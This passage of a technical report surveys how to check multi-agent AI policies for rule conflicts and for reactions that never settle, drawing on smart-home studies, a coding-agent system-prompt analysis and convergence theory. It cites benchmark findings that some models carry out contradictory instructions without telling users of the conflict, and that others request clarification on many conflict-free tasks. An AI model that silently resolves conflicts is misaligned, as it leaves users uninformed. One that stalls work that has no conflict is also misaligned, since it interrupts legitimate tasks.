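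A result of "both" doesn't determine what the software should do. Somebody has to choose the response, and refusing the payment while alerting a person seems sensible. Four-valued results are most useful before deployment, when people still have time to correct the rules.

### Conflicts that a check of pairs can miss

Comparing two rules at a time, as the checker has done so far, can miss conflicts that involve more agents. Suppose that three agents may each reserve up to 40 per cent of a shared computing cluster. Every pair passes the check because two agents need at most 80 per cent, but all three could claim 120 per cent. Smaller shares make the fault harder to find by testing groups of agents. If each agent may reserve 5 per cent, the conflict appears only with twenty-one agents, so a checker could test every group of up to twenty without finding anything wrong. As with the pool of credits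 earlier, the checker can find the fault by adding up everything that the agents can claim at once.

Rules without quantities can produce the same kind of fault. Suppose one rule requires a purchasing agent to order spare parts from supplier X or Y, a second forbids orders from X during a contract dispute, and a third forbids buying safety-critical parts from Y. The agent can always obey any two of these rules, but it cannot obey all three if it needs a safety-critical part during a dispute with X. A solver finds this case if the checker gives it all the rules at once. Many solvers can also identify a small set of conflicting rules, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole policy.

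Chains of rules are easier to find. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a flat with three home-automation rules. The first runs a robot vacuum cleaner on a schedule. The second records that someone is present when the sensor in the entrance hall detects movement. The third unlocks the front door during the day if someone is present. If the vacuum cleaner passes the sensor during the day while the flat is empty, the front door unlocks. All three rules contribute to this failure, but each link involves only two of them. A checker can therefore find the links by comparing pairs of rules and then join them, provided somebody has declared that the vacuum cleaner can set off the sensor.

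Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, used this method on apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home-automation platform. They found three apps in the platform's public repository that could trigger one another in sequence. The first turned on power outlets when it detected movement, the second changed the home's mode when a switch changed, and the third restored saved settings, including door locks, when the home entered a particular mode. With all three installed, movement could unlock a door, so a burglar who could fool the motion sensor could get in.

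It is unclear how often contradictions arise only in groups of three or more agents. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz, 2021) cites eight earlier publications for the claim that most feature interactions in software involve two features, but gives no figure for the share that involves three or more. People who search mainly for interactions between pairs will also find mainly those. The claim may apply less well to AI agents, because it concerns optional features of software products, whereas separate agents often draw on a common budget or quota. A large group can exceed a shared limit even when every pair stays within it. It is reasonable to check pairs first, since they probably account for most contradictions, and then to add up the claims on each declared resource, which takes very little computing.

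### Evidence from home automation

Home automation provides the largest body of evidence on rules written independently and then run together. Residents install apps from different developers, and usually nobody examines the whole set. A typical rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. For example, when the television comes on (trigger) and the temperature is above 30°C (condition), the window opens (action).

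Chi and colleagues built HomeGuard, which extracts such rules from an app's code and uses a constraint solver to compare them. It reports a direct clash if two rules have the same trigger, their conditions can hold together, and they send opposite commands to the same device. To test whether such clashes have real effects, the researchers wrote a second app that closed the window if it was raining when the television came on, and ran both apps on the same window switch in hot, wet conditions. In some runs the switch only turned on or only turned off, and in others it did both, in either order, so nobody could have predicted from the rules whether the window would end up open.

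HomeGuard also had to read apps written by other people. It correctly extracted the rules of 124 out of 146 apps from the public repository at the first attempt. The failures included apps with non-standard device names or undocumented functions, and the researchers extended the tool to handle the ones they found. Misreading an app causes the same problem as mistranslating a written policy.

The researchers then compared, pair by pair, the 90 apps that control devices. They found many clashes and verified them on simulated devices and some real ones. In one case, an app locks the door when the resident leaves, and another lets the resident toggle appliances and locks by tapping a button on a phone. If the resident goes out and then taps the button to lock up, the tap unlocks the door that the first app has just locked. Each app works as described, but the button reverses the lock's current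 state, and the resident does not know that the first app has already changed it.

These results do not show how common such clashes are in people's homes. Chi and colleagues could not try every way of connecting the apps to devices, so they assumed that two apps controlling the same type of device controlled the same device. That overstates the number of clashes in a home with several lamps or locks. But the check also missed faults that depend on timing. Yu and Liu (2021) modelled features such as concurrent rules and delays, identified nine new types of faulty interaction, and confirmed them on two commercial platforms.

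In the most recent of these studies, from June 2026, Marghalani and colleagues tested how much a checker improves when it has information about how devices affect one another. They used 203 rules in 70 apartments of a smart building to compare a language model given only the rules with the same model connected to a graph of devices, rooms and physical effects. The graph might record that a security camera draws its power from a plug that an energy-saving rule switches off at night. They scored both versions with F1, which combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the checker reports, and has a maximum of 1.

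The model scored 0.59 with the rules alone and 0.79 with the graph. Adding worked examples to the model's instructions raised the score with the graph to 0.95 but barely raised the score without it. This makes sense, because the model can't learn from worked examples which plug the camera uses. For office agents, the equivalent information would be which files, accounts and queues each agent reads and changes.

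The 0.95 comes from apartments that averaged about three rules each, so the study does not show how well the method works on a large set of rules. Somebody also has to add the physical effects to the graph, and the effects people overlook are likely to be the ones that cause surprises. Since a language model makes the final judgement, a report of no conflict is weaker evidence than a solver's result, which covers every case the declarations describe.

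### Instructions left in ordinary language

Many of the rules that govern an agent built on a language model are in its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer supplies before any user request. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examines the system prompts of three coding agents for instructions that interfere with one another. Its most detailed analysis covers a 1,490-line version of the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from February 2026.

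Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks, each labelled by subject and by whether it required, forbade, advised or informed. Five rules defined what counted as interference, such as one block requiring a tool that another forbade. Comparing every block with every other under all five rules would have taken about 15,680 evaluations. Discarding pairs with unrelated subjects or compatible labels left between 100 and 200. The payment checker narrows its comparisons similarly, by first collecting the rules about the same action.

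The analysis found 21 interference patterns. Four were direct contradictions between an instruction always to use the to-do list tool and instructions never to use it when saving code changes or submitting them for review. Thirteen were overlaps, in which the prompt repeated an instruction in slightly different words. These were consistent when analyzed, but could become contradictions if someone edited one copy and forgot the others. Two involved unclear priorities. The last two were hidden dependencies, including one between the agent's planning mode, which restricts the file-editing tools, and a general ban on using the command line to work with files. Together, these restrictions could leave the agent with no permitted way to change a file.

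Mason judged that a program could detect all but one of the 21 patterns, the planning-mode problem, by comparing subjects and labels. This is not a measured detection rate, because the 21 patterns are both the result of the analysis and the standard for judging it, and no second person labelled the prompt independently. Most of the difficult work is also in the labelling, since the comparison is trivial once a person has marked one block as requiring a tool and another as forbidding it. The study therefore supports the view that contradictions in prompts are often simple, but it does not show how well a program could find them in unlabelled text.

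In a looser search, several language models read the three prompts and noted anything interesting, producing 152 findings. In the paper's second version, from October 2026, Mason withdrew the claim that human review had guarded against invented findings, so nobody knows how many of the 152 are right. Some are easy to verify from the prompts. The prompt for Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, requires a sentence of explanation before every tool use but limits output to fewer than three lines. If each explanation takes a line, the agent can obey both instructions when it uses one or two tools, but not three. A checker would find this conflict only if it treated the number of tool uses as an unknown, like the amount in the payment example.

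Mason also argues that the agent resolving a conflict cannot be the one that detects it, because the judgement that lets a model work around contradictory instructions also hides the contradiction. Experiments in *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggest a narrower conclusion. They used 100 instructions for tasks such as writing emails and stories, with added requirements that contradicted existing ones. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

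The best models did well when asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 achieved an average F1 of 91.5 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 per cent. When given instructions to carry out that contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5 per cent of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet warned users most often, but in only 45 per cent of cases. Models can often detect a conflict when that is their task, but they frequently fail to mention one while doing something else. A developer can therefore use the same model as a checker, as long as it checks the instructions as a separate task before deployment.

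An agent told to look for conflicts as it works may also report conflicts that don't exist. When He and colleagues tried this with four models, the models asked for clarification on 82 to 96 per cent of the instructions with one conflict and on 22 to 53 per cent of those with none. A false alarm in a review before deployment takes someone a few minutes to read, but in a working agent it interrupts a task that had no conflict.

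The detection scores probably overstate how well these models would do on real policies. Human annotators revised any ambiguous conflicts, such as a request for a "brief" email of 150 to 200 words, and company policies contain many such conflicts. Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were also harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7 per cent when both requirements were of the same kind and 74.6 per cent when they were not. However, the newest model tested dates from September 2025, and later ones may be better at both detecting and reporting conflicts.

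He and colleagues also found that a model is more likely to follow a requirement if it comes later in the instruction. So when two requirements in a prompt contradict each other, the model tends to follow the later one, though not always, and even if nobody intended it to take priority. Stating the priorities in the prompt does not solve this. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attached numbered priorities to conflicting instructions, with up to 12 levels, and told the models which number should take priority. On 853 tasks, leading models of early 2026 such as GPT-5.4 succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time.

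The scoring was strict, because a model failed a task if it missed a single instruction that should have taken priority. If a task has six such instructions and a model follows each one 86 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it passes about 40 per cent of tasks. The models may therefore have handled most individual conflicts correctly, but a payment limit that fails one time in seven is still unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing only the format of the priority labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8 per cent.

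It is safer to settle the priorities before the instructions reach the agent. The to-do list contradiction in Claude Code's prompt needs only an exception to the general instruction for saving or submitting code. For the payment rules, the developer should give the agent a single instruction that includes the approval requirement, and also enforce the $10,000 limit in software outside the agent.

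## Checking whether the agents' reactions settle

The rules for the cost agent and the speed agent do not contradict each other, but the agents may still keep adding and removing servers forever. Whether they do depends on their declared reactions to each other.

Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, define a model for checking whether agents' reactions settle. Each agent has a finite set of actions and keeps its latest action until it chooses another. The joint state consists of all the agents' current actions. An agent's reaction function determines its next action from the joint states so far. At each step, a schedule picks any number of agents, from none to all. Those agents react simultaneously to the same history, and the rest keep their current actions.

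A schedule is fair if it picks every agent infinitely often, so an agent may wait a long time for its turn but never forever. The system converges only if the joint state eventually stops changing for good from every starting point and under every fair schedule. This strict standard suits agents that run on separate machines with nobody coordinating them, because a timing pattern that never occurred in testing may occur after months of operation. Fairness excludes permanent crashes, so if an agent could drop out, the owner should repeat the check with that agent frozen.

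The model also assumes that every agent sees a new action immediately. Jaggard and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, but the assumption does not weaken their main result, which is about agents failing to settle. It is riskier in a check meant to prove that agents will settle, because a late message can set off reactions that the model leaves out. If messages take time to arrive, the checker has to include those in transit in the joint state.

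### Searching the joint states for endless cycles

Suppose two agents, A and B, exchange data files, and each saves its next file in the format that the other used last, either CSV or JSON. If they start with different formats, will they end up with the same one? For agents like these, which react only to the current joint state, a checker can answer the question in four steps:

1. List every joint state.
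2. For each joint state and each set of agents that may act together, work out the next joint state. Draw a transition to it and label the transition with the agents that acted.
3. Group the joint states so that the agents can get from any state in a group to any other state in the same group.
4. In each group of two or more states, look for every agent's name on the transitions inside the group. An agent counts even if it acted and kept its current action.

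If a group contains transitions for all the agents, a fair schedule can keep them moving around inside it for ever. If no group does, the system converges. The file agents have four joint states and three sets of agents that may act:

| Formats of A and B | Only A acts | Only B acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV, CSV | No change | No change | No change |
| CSV, JSON | JSON, JSON | CSV, CSV | JSON, CSV |
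| JSON, CSV | CSV, CSV | JSON, JSON | CSV, JSON |
| JSON, JSON | No change | No change | No change |

The two states with different formats form a group because the agents can move back and forth between them by acting at the same time. Since both agents act at every step, the schedule is fair, and they can keep swapping formats forever.

A checker that let only one agent act at a time would have missed this, since any single move makes the formats match. *Dynamics on Games* (Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of graph for players who keep revising their strategies. In its internet routing example, the players always settle if they move one at a time but can cycle forever if they move simultaneously.

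The method also works for agents with memory and for declarations that give a range of possible reactions, but both make the graph larger, and it can quickly become too large to build in full. The next section discusses this problem.

### Working through the two server agents

Let *r* be the load, measured as the number of servers it would keep fully busy, and let *N* be the number of servers running, which is at least one. Utilisation is then *r*/*N*. Neither agent has memory, so under a steady load the joint state is *N*.

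The declared thresholds are 0.65 for removing a server and 0.55 for adding one. Every number is below 0.65 or above 0.55, and those between the two are both, so at least one agent always has a reason to act. No value of *N* is therefore a resting state, a joint state that no agent's policy would change. The only exception is a load of 0.55 or less on a single server, because the cost agent cannot remove that server.

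Suppose the owner then widens the gap, so that the cost agent removes a server only below 0.45 and the speed agent adds one only above 0.70. Between these thresholds lies a dead band, a range in which neither agent acts. For a load of 3, the two versions compare as follows:

| Servers | Utilisation | Thresholds 0.65 and 0.55 | Thresholds 0.45 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | Speed agent adds | Speed agent adds |
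| 5 | 0.60 | Both act | Neither acts |
| 6 | 0.50 | Cost agent removes | Neither acts |
| 7 | 0.43 | Cost agent removes | Cost agent removes |

With the original thresholds, the cost agent can cut the pool from five servers to four, the speed agent restores the fifth, and the cycle repeats. Because both agents act in this cycle, it can continue forever under a fair schedule. If they always look at the same moment, one server shuts down and another starts every minute, while *N* stays at 5. A checker should also flag any joint state in which agents keep acting, because it would treat that run as settled if it recorded only *N*.

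With the wider gap, any *N* between *r*/0.70 and *r*/0.45 is a resting state. For a load of 3, those limits are about 4.3 and 6.7, so the pool can rest at five or six servers. Only one agent has a reason to act on each side of this range, so a smaller pool grows to five, a larger one shrinks to six, and the agents pass the check.

They pass it only for that load. At a load of 0.8, the limits are about 1.1 and 1.8, with no whole number between them. One server runs at 0.80, so the speed agent adds another, and the two then run at 0.40, so the cost agent removes one. The same thing happens at every load between 0.70 and 0.90, and an owner who checked only a load of 3 would miss it.

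A constraint solver can check all loads at once, as it did with payment amounts earlier. The pool can cycle between *N* and *N* + 1 servers if *r*/*N* is above 0.70 and *r*/(*N* + 1) is below 0.45. A load can meet both conditions only if 0.70*N* is less than 0.45(*N* + 1), which means *N* is less than 1.8. The pool can therefore cycle only between one server and two.

More generally, suppose the cost agent removes servers below a threshold *L*, the speed agent adds them above a threshold *U*, and the pool never has fewer than *m* servers. The agents cannot undo each other's moves if *U*/*L* is at least (*m* + 1)/*m*. The required ratio is 2 for a minimum of one server, 1.5 for two and 1.1 for ten. The owner could lower the removal threshold to 0.35 or always keep two servers running. The limits of 0.50 and 0.70 that worked earlier for a pool of ten have a ratio of 1.4, so they need a minimum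 of three servers. These results assume a steady load. If the load keeps changing, the pool size may keep changing too.

Microsoft's *Flapping in Autoscale* describes the same fault in a cloud service where one controller both adds and removes servers. If the controller adds a server when processor use is above 50 per cent and removes one when it is below 30 per cent, a load that takes up 56 per cent of one server makes the pool alternate between one and two servers. Microsoft advises leaving an adequate margin between the two thresholds, such as adding a server at 600 threads (tasks in progress) per server and removing one below 400. By the rule above, this margin is too narrow for a pool that can shrink to one server, since 700 threads would make it alternate between one and two.

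As another safeguard for such cases, the service estimates what the utilisation would be after removing a server, and it skips or reduces the removal if that level would trigger an addition. The cost agent could do the same, but it would need the speed agent's threshold.

### Faults that depend on the size of the system

Size also matters in systems with many more controllers. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) checks Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of machines. A scheduler places copies of a program, called pods, on the machines. A deployment controller replaces missing pods, and an optional descheduler evicts pods that are in the wrong place.

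In one failure users reported, the scheduler was configured to prefer an even spread of pods but could not achieve one because its preferences conflicted. The descheduler treated the even spread as required, so it evicted some pods. The deployment controller created replacements, the scheduler placed them unevenly again, and the cycle never ended.

Kivi passes a model of the controllers to SPIN, a program that searches every order in which they can act. The failure with the descheduler had occurred on five machines with at least ten pods, but Kivi reproduced it with three machines and six pods. None of the eight failures in the study needed a larger cluster. Liu and colleagues therefore start with the smallest clusters and stop at about twice the size the known failures required. They try every combination of sizes in that range, because a fault that occurs at one size may not occur at another.

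If this method finds no problems, that is good evidence about larger clusters, but not proof. The method suits the server agents well, because adding or removing one server changes utilisation most in a small pool. But the method would miss the conflict in the previous section that appears only when twenty-one agents each reserve 5 per cent of a cluster. Liu and colleagues warn that their approach may not work for faults that depend on proportions or absolute amounts.

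### Why two possible endings rule out a guarantee

For some agents, a checker can rule out guaranteed convergence without building the graph. A joint state is a limit state if at least one fair run reaches it and stays there. The main theorem of Jaggard and colleagues applies when every agent ignores its own past actions and has bounded recall, which means that it reacts only to a fixed number of recent steps. If such a system has more than one limit state, at least one fair schedule keeps it from converging.

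A limit state need not be a resting state. Suppose an agent chooses CSV at even-numbered steps and JSON at odd-numbered ones. If the schedule picks it only at even-numbered steps, it stays on CSV forever, so CSV is a limit state. CSV is not a resting state, because the agent would switch to JSON if it acted at an odd-numbered step. Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2011) point out in *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* that limit states and resting states are the same for agents that follow a fixed rule and react only to the current joint state. For those agents, a checker can have a solver search for two different resting states.

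The proof is easiest to follow for agents of that kind. A joint state is committed if every fair schedule leads from it to the same ending. Two committed states that differ only in one agent's action must have the same ending as each other. If that agent acts next, it makes the same choice in both states, because it ignores its own action and everything else it sees is the same. Both runs are then in the same joint state.

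If every joint state were committed, changing one agent's action at a time could turn any joint state into any other without changing the ending. There would then be only one ending. But the theorem assumes at least two, so at least one joint state must be uncommitted.

From an uncommitted state, it is always possible to schedule moves so that any given agent acts and the system is still uncommitted afterwards. Otherwise, every move that included this agent would lead to a committed state, and a longer version of the same argument shows that all those states would have the same ending. Since a fair schedule must eventually include the agent, the original state would already have been committed. Repeating this for each agent in turn gives a fair schedule that never reaches a committed state. Every resting state is committed, so the agents never come to rest under this schedule.

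The full proof handles longer memories by treating several recent joint states as one. It adapts a method that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson introduced in 1985 to show that a broad class of protocols cannot guarantee agreement among computers if even one may fail. In the theorem about agents, nothing fails, and only the agents' reactions keep them from settling.

The file agents meet both assumptions and have two resting states, so the theorem applies, and their endless swapping is an example of it. Jaggard and colleagues apply it to a much larger case, in which people choose between two technologies and each person follows the majority of their friends. In any network with at least one friendship, some starting point and some fair schedule will keep people switching forever.

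The theorem does not show how likely this is. Suppose each file agent acts with probability one half at each step, independently of the other. If their formats differ, the probability that exactly one of them acts, making the formats match, is also one half. They agree after two steps on average, and the chance that they still disagree after ten steps is less than 0.1 per cent.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a system with a single resting state will settle. Suppose the file agents can also use XML, and each switches to XML if the other is using it. Otherwise, A copies B's format, while B chooses whichever of CSV and JSON A is not using. The only resting state is both agents using XML. If both start with CSV, B changes to JSON, A follows, B goes back to CSV, and they never reach XML.

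### Why the theorem does not cover the server agents

With the wide dead band and a load of 3, the server agents have two resting states and still settle from every starting size. This is possible because their reactions depend on their own past actions. To fit them into the model, a checker could record how many servers each agent has added or removed so far and calculate *N* from those totals. The speed agent's next total is either its current total or one more, so it depends on the agent's past actions.

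The proof fails at the step where two runs merge. One pool can have five servers and another six, where the only difference is a server that the speed agent added. If the speed agent acts, it changes neither pool, so they remain different.

Jaggard and colleagues gave a smaller example in 2011, which one can picture as two workers. If both are idle, any worker who acts starts working. Otherwise, each carries on as before. This system has three resting states and always reaches one of them.

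Agents with long memories can also fall outside the theorem. Suppose A copies B, and B uses CSV until it sees A change from CSV to JSON, after which B always uses JSON. These agents always settle on either CSV or JSON. B only has to remember whether it has seen A make that change, but it has to remember this indefinitely.

An agent that runs on a language model usually sees its own earlier messages, so the theorem may not cover it either. But its reactions may still never settle, so the owner needs the graph or one of the conditions that guarantee convergence.

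### Conditions that guarantee settling

One such condition is that some quantity falls with every move. If there are only finitely many joint states, the quantity cannot keep falling, so the agents must eventually stop moving. Suppose ten agents share two queues, and an agent switches only if that would put it in a shorter queue. Each switch lowers the sum of the squared queue lengths by at least 2. Game theorists call a game with such a quantity a potential game.

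The argument covers only moves that reduce the sum of squares. If all ten agents are in one queue and move at the same time, they all switch to the other, the sum stays at 100, and they can go back and forth forever. The owner of the queues could prevent this by accepting one switch at a time. The energy buyers from the start of the report behave in much the same way as the ten agents.

A wide enough dead band works for the same reason. Under a steady load, each move by the server agents brings the pool one server closer to its nearest resting size, and the two agents never have a reason to act at the same time.

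The quantity only has to fall over each full round, not at every step. *Market Dynamics of Best-Response with Lookahead* (2016) considers sellers who each change their prices at their own varying pace. A round ends once every seller has updated at least once. When buyers readily substitute one product for another, the distance between current and stable prices shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Prices can take any value, so settling here means getting ever closer to stable prices.

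The agents' reactions also settle when dependence runs only one way. Suppose a sales agent sets a delivery date, a warehouse agent schedules the packing to suit that date, and a courier agent books a van to suit the packing time. If no agent's choice affects an agent earlier in the chain, the sales agent settles first, then the warehouse agent, then the courier agent. One can check for this by drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent that reacts to it and confirming that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

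François Robert proved in 1980 that such a system has exactly one resting state. Richard (2013) adds in *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks* that every sequence of single moves leads to that state. According to *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network* (2020), *n* agents that all act at every step reach it within *n* steps. These results concern agents with two options each, but the argument about the delivery chain works for any finite number of options.

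Many useful systems contain loops, and some loops are less harmful than others. *Boolean automata isolated cycles and tangential double-cycles dynamics* (Demongeot, Melliti and colleagues, 2022) surveys research on how loops differ, which began with models of genes switching one another on and off. An arrow from one agent to another is negative if a change in the first pushes the second in the opposite direction. The agents can oscillate indefinitely only if some loop has an odd number of negative arrows, and they can have more than one resting state only if some loop has an even number.

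The file agents form a loop with no negative arrows, which is consistent with their two resting states. They can still swap formats forever if they move at the same time, because the result about oscillation assumes that agents move one at a time. If we add XML and let B choose the opposite of A's format, this introduces a negative arrow, and the agents can oscillate even when they take turns.

Limiting how long each agent can wait between actions can also help reactions settle. In another example from Jaggard and colleagues, each agent has two possible actions, which can be pictured as having a warning light on or off. An agent turns its light on if it sees any other light on, and off if it sees none. With ten agents, a single light can pass from agent to agent forever, but only if the agents act in overlapping pairs (1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and so on). Each agent must then wait while the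 light goes round. If every agent acts at least once in any eight consecutive steps, this pattern is impossible and the lights settle. If the limit is nine steps, the light can keep moving. This guarantee holds only while the agents meet their declared deadlines.

### Agents that choose at random

Random timing makes the standard easier to meet. If agents have a fixed chance of leaving a cycle each time they go round it, they will almost certainly leave it eventually. The checker then only has to look for traps, which are groups of two or more joint states that the agents cannot leave. If the agents can reach a resting state from every joint state, there are no traps, and they settle with probability one.

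*Asynchronous simulation of Boolean networks by monotone Boolean networks* (2016) shows that agents with two options who tend to follow one another can always get from any joint state to a resting state by moving one at a time. An example is people choosing between two technologies who each follow the majority of their friends. They could keep switching forever, depending on when each person reconsiders, but they settle with probability one if a randomly chosen person reconsiders at each step.

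Random timing does not remove every trap. Once neither file agent uses XML, no order of moves leads either agent back to it, so the agents with three formats keep changing formats whatever the timing. The timing must also actually be random. Two agents started by the same hourly timer act together every time, like the two copies of Call ASAP that kept blocking each other's calls. Adding a random delay to each agent would stop them from always acting at the same time.

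Agents built on language models may also act at random, since a model can produce different outputs for the same input. In 2011, Jaggard and colleagues stated their theorem for randomised agents too, but the 2018 version covers only agents with fixed reactions, so it is safer not to apply the theorem to a model that samples its outputs. Randomised agents may have no resting state. Suppose the file agents take turns and each copies the other's format correctly 99 per cent of the time. Their formats match after 99 per cent of steps, but sooner or later one of them always makes another mistake. The owner of such agents needs to decide how much of the time they must be in an acceptable state.

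### Agents that learn

Economists and computer scientists have studied similar questions in work on learning in games. In the simplest method, best response, each agent chooses the action that is best for it given what the others are doing now. A joint state is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own action. If best responses are always unique, each agent's choice depends only on the other agents' current actions, so the theorem applies. The agents can then keep changing their actions forever in a game with two or more Nash equilibria.

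*Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (2025) proves that, in one class of these games, agents who choose best responses at random times converge with probability one to a set of equilibria. This is weaker than convergence to a single joint state, because the agents may keep moving within the set.

Another remedy is to make agents switch less readily. In *Approximate Best-Response Dynamics in Random Interference Games* (2017), players choose channels that others may also be using. A player keeps its current channel if it is close enough to the best one available, and otherwise picks at random among channels that are even closer to the best. This process converges in almost all large games of the type studied. The tolerance acts like the dead band between the server thresholds. It also makes each player's choice depend on its own current action, so the theorem doesn't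 apply to these players.

More sophisticated learners try to minimise regret, which is how much better they could have done by following some simple alternative throughout. They would not swap file formats for ever, since either could have matched the other agent half the time by sticking to one format. Jaggard and colleagues observe that the standard guarantees for these learners still hold when agents act at different times, provided there is a limit on how long any agent waits.

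Those guarantees concern averages over time. The share of time that the agents spend in each joint state may approach a stable pattern even while the agents keep switching between states. For some methods, this pattern is a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by systematically replacing one action with another. Stable averages may be enough if only the average monthly cost matters, but not if every change interrupts a service.

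A learning agent is also hard to represent in a graph of joint states, because its reactions may depend on everything it has seen. An owner can avoid this problem by enforcing limits of the kind described earlier, set at 0.35 for removals and 0.70 for additions if the pool can shrink to one server. Under a steady load, the pool then stops changing however the agents learn or choose. It may not stop at a useful size, though, because an agent that never adds a server also stays within the limits.

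## Keeping the computation within reach

Ten agents with four possible actions each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, joint states. Any non-empty group of the ten may act together. There are 1,023 such groups, so the graph has about 1.07 billion transitions. A program that handled a million transitions a second would need about 18 minutes. Twenty such agents have about 1.1 trillion joint states, and the same program would need more than 36,000 years.

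Memory makes the graph grow in a similar way. If agents react to the last two joint states, the checker has to treat each pair of joint states as a single state, which squares the number of states. Ten agents with this memory have as many states as twenty without it. But agents may need to remember much less. If each of the ten remembers only whether its last action succeeded, this adds one yes-or-no entry per agent and multiplies the number of states by 1,024, to about 1.07 billion.

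The number of checks for rule conflicts grows more slowly. A set of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. If the rules divide evenly among 20 unrelated actions, only 900 pairs concern the same action. A solver that receives all the rules at once doesn't have to check each triple separately, but its search can still be slow.

### Why no method is fast in every case

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can verify quickly. Finding a rule conflict is usually a problem of this kind. The search may take a long time, but once the solver has found a conflicting case, such as a $15,000 invoice that nobody has approved, it can easily test that case against the rules. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all of NP, and nobody has found one. The standard example is deciding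 whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once, so we shouldn't expect a solver to be fast on every set of rules.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and PSPACE-complete problems are its hardest. Most researchers believe these are harder than NP-complete problems, partly because their answers may have no short proof. For example, agents might pass through a trillion joint states before repeating one, and a list of those states would be too long to check quickly.

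Jaggard and colleagues proved that deciding convergence is PSPACE-complete when agents react only to the current joint state and declare their reactions as logic circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT operations). Their proof shows that agents can imitate a simple computer with a fixed-length tape of symbols and a head that reads and rewrites one symbol at a time.

Each cell has its own agent, whose current action is the symbol in that cell. Another agent represents the head, and its action specifies a cell, the symbol to write there and the direction to move next. When the cell's agent acts, it copies that symbol. The head's agent waits until it sees the copy before taking the next step, so the order in which the agents act can delay the computation but not change it. The agents stop changing their actions if the computer halts and keep changing them if it does not. They therefore converge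 only if the computer halts from every starting condition, and deciding whether it does is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

The declarations for these agents are short, but their runs can be very long. With a tape of 40 binary cells, the computer can count through about 1.1 trillion values. Each cell agent depends on its own past actions, because it keeps its symbol until the head changes it. Jaggard and colleagues report that Engelberg and others later proved the same result for agents that ignore their own actions.

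If PSPACE is larger than NP, as most researchers believe, no checker can be fast on every set of declarations, and no general kind of short certificate can prove convergence for every set of agents that converges. But the theorem does not show that any particular set is hard to check. One inequality was enough to check the two server agents at every steady load, and a delivery chain of any length is easy to check if no agent affects an earlier one.

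*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying and verifying language-model agents, discusses whether a group of agents can force a particular outcome. If the agents remember everything but cannot see each other's internal state, this question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case. An owner can often ask a narrower question instead, such as whether the declared reactions settle.

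### Limiting what a policy can express

A policy language can keep checks fast by leaving out features that are hard to analyse. *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the access-policy language described earlier, shows that even a small feature can affect the analysis. In Cedar, a team can belong to a larger team but never to itself, even through other teams. A solver that isn't given this rule may raise a false alarm about a problem that could arise only if teams A and B belonged to each other.

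Cedar's compiler adds the restriction only for the teams and other items that the policy refers to. This is enough to remove the false alarm, because nothing else can affect the policy's result. Adding the restriction for every possible team would also remove the false alarm, but would make the problem undecidable, so the solver would sometimes time out or return "unknown".

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five analyses from a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, including one that tests whether a set of policies refuses every request. The software found possible mistakes by policy authors in three of eight benchmarks. On example applications, it took less than 20 milliseconds to generate a query and less than 40 to solve it, so ordinary access policies are evidently far from the computational worst case.

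These analyses examine one request at a time, so they would miss the split payment described earlier unless each request included a running total. They also cannot show whether two agents will keep undoing each other's work.

### Leaving out detail

Many systems need a richer description than an access policy provides. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* that models of real systems can be too large even to generate. Abstraction makes a model smaller by treating many joint states as one.

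Suppose the server pool can contain up to 1,000 servers and the agents use the wide dead band. The checker could record only whether the pool is too small, acceptable or too large, instead of the exact number of servers. This reduces 1,000 states to three, but it hides progress. Adding a server to a pool that is too small may leave it too small, so the checker would report that the speed agent might add servers forever. This is a false alarm, because the real pool eventually becomes large enough. The owner can prevent the false alarm by declaring that each addition reduces the shortfall.

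An inaccurate abstraction can still be safe to use if it can match every move of the real agents. It may also allow moves they can't make. Brihaye and colleagues use this relation, known as simulation, to prove that if the model always stops eventually, so do the agents it simulates. A pass on the model therefore holds for the real agents, and people only have to review the alarms, which the extra moves may have caused.

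*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to workflow graphs, in which a developer lists the steps an agent can take and the transitions between them. The program extracts the graph from software written in any of four common agent frameworks. It then tests, for example, whether the agent can always reach an exit. This took about 0.1 seconds on artificial graphs with 5,000 steps, although the 18 workflows in the main test had only 5 to 12 steps each.

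The program treats every conditional branch as possible. Suppose a workflow requests approval for payments above $10,000 and later sends payments above $10,000 through a different bank. The program would consider a payment that is below the limit at the first branch and above it at the second. It could then report a large payment without approval, which can't happen if the amount stays the same. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often such false alarms occur.

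### Checking only the agents that share something

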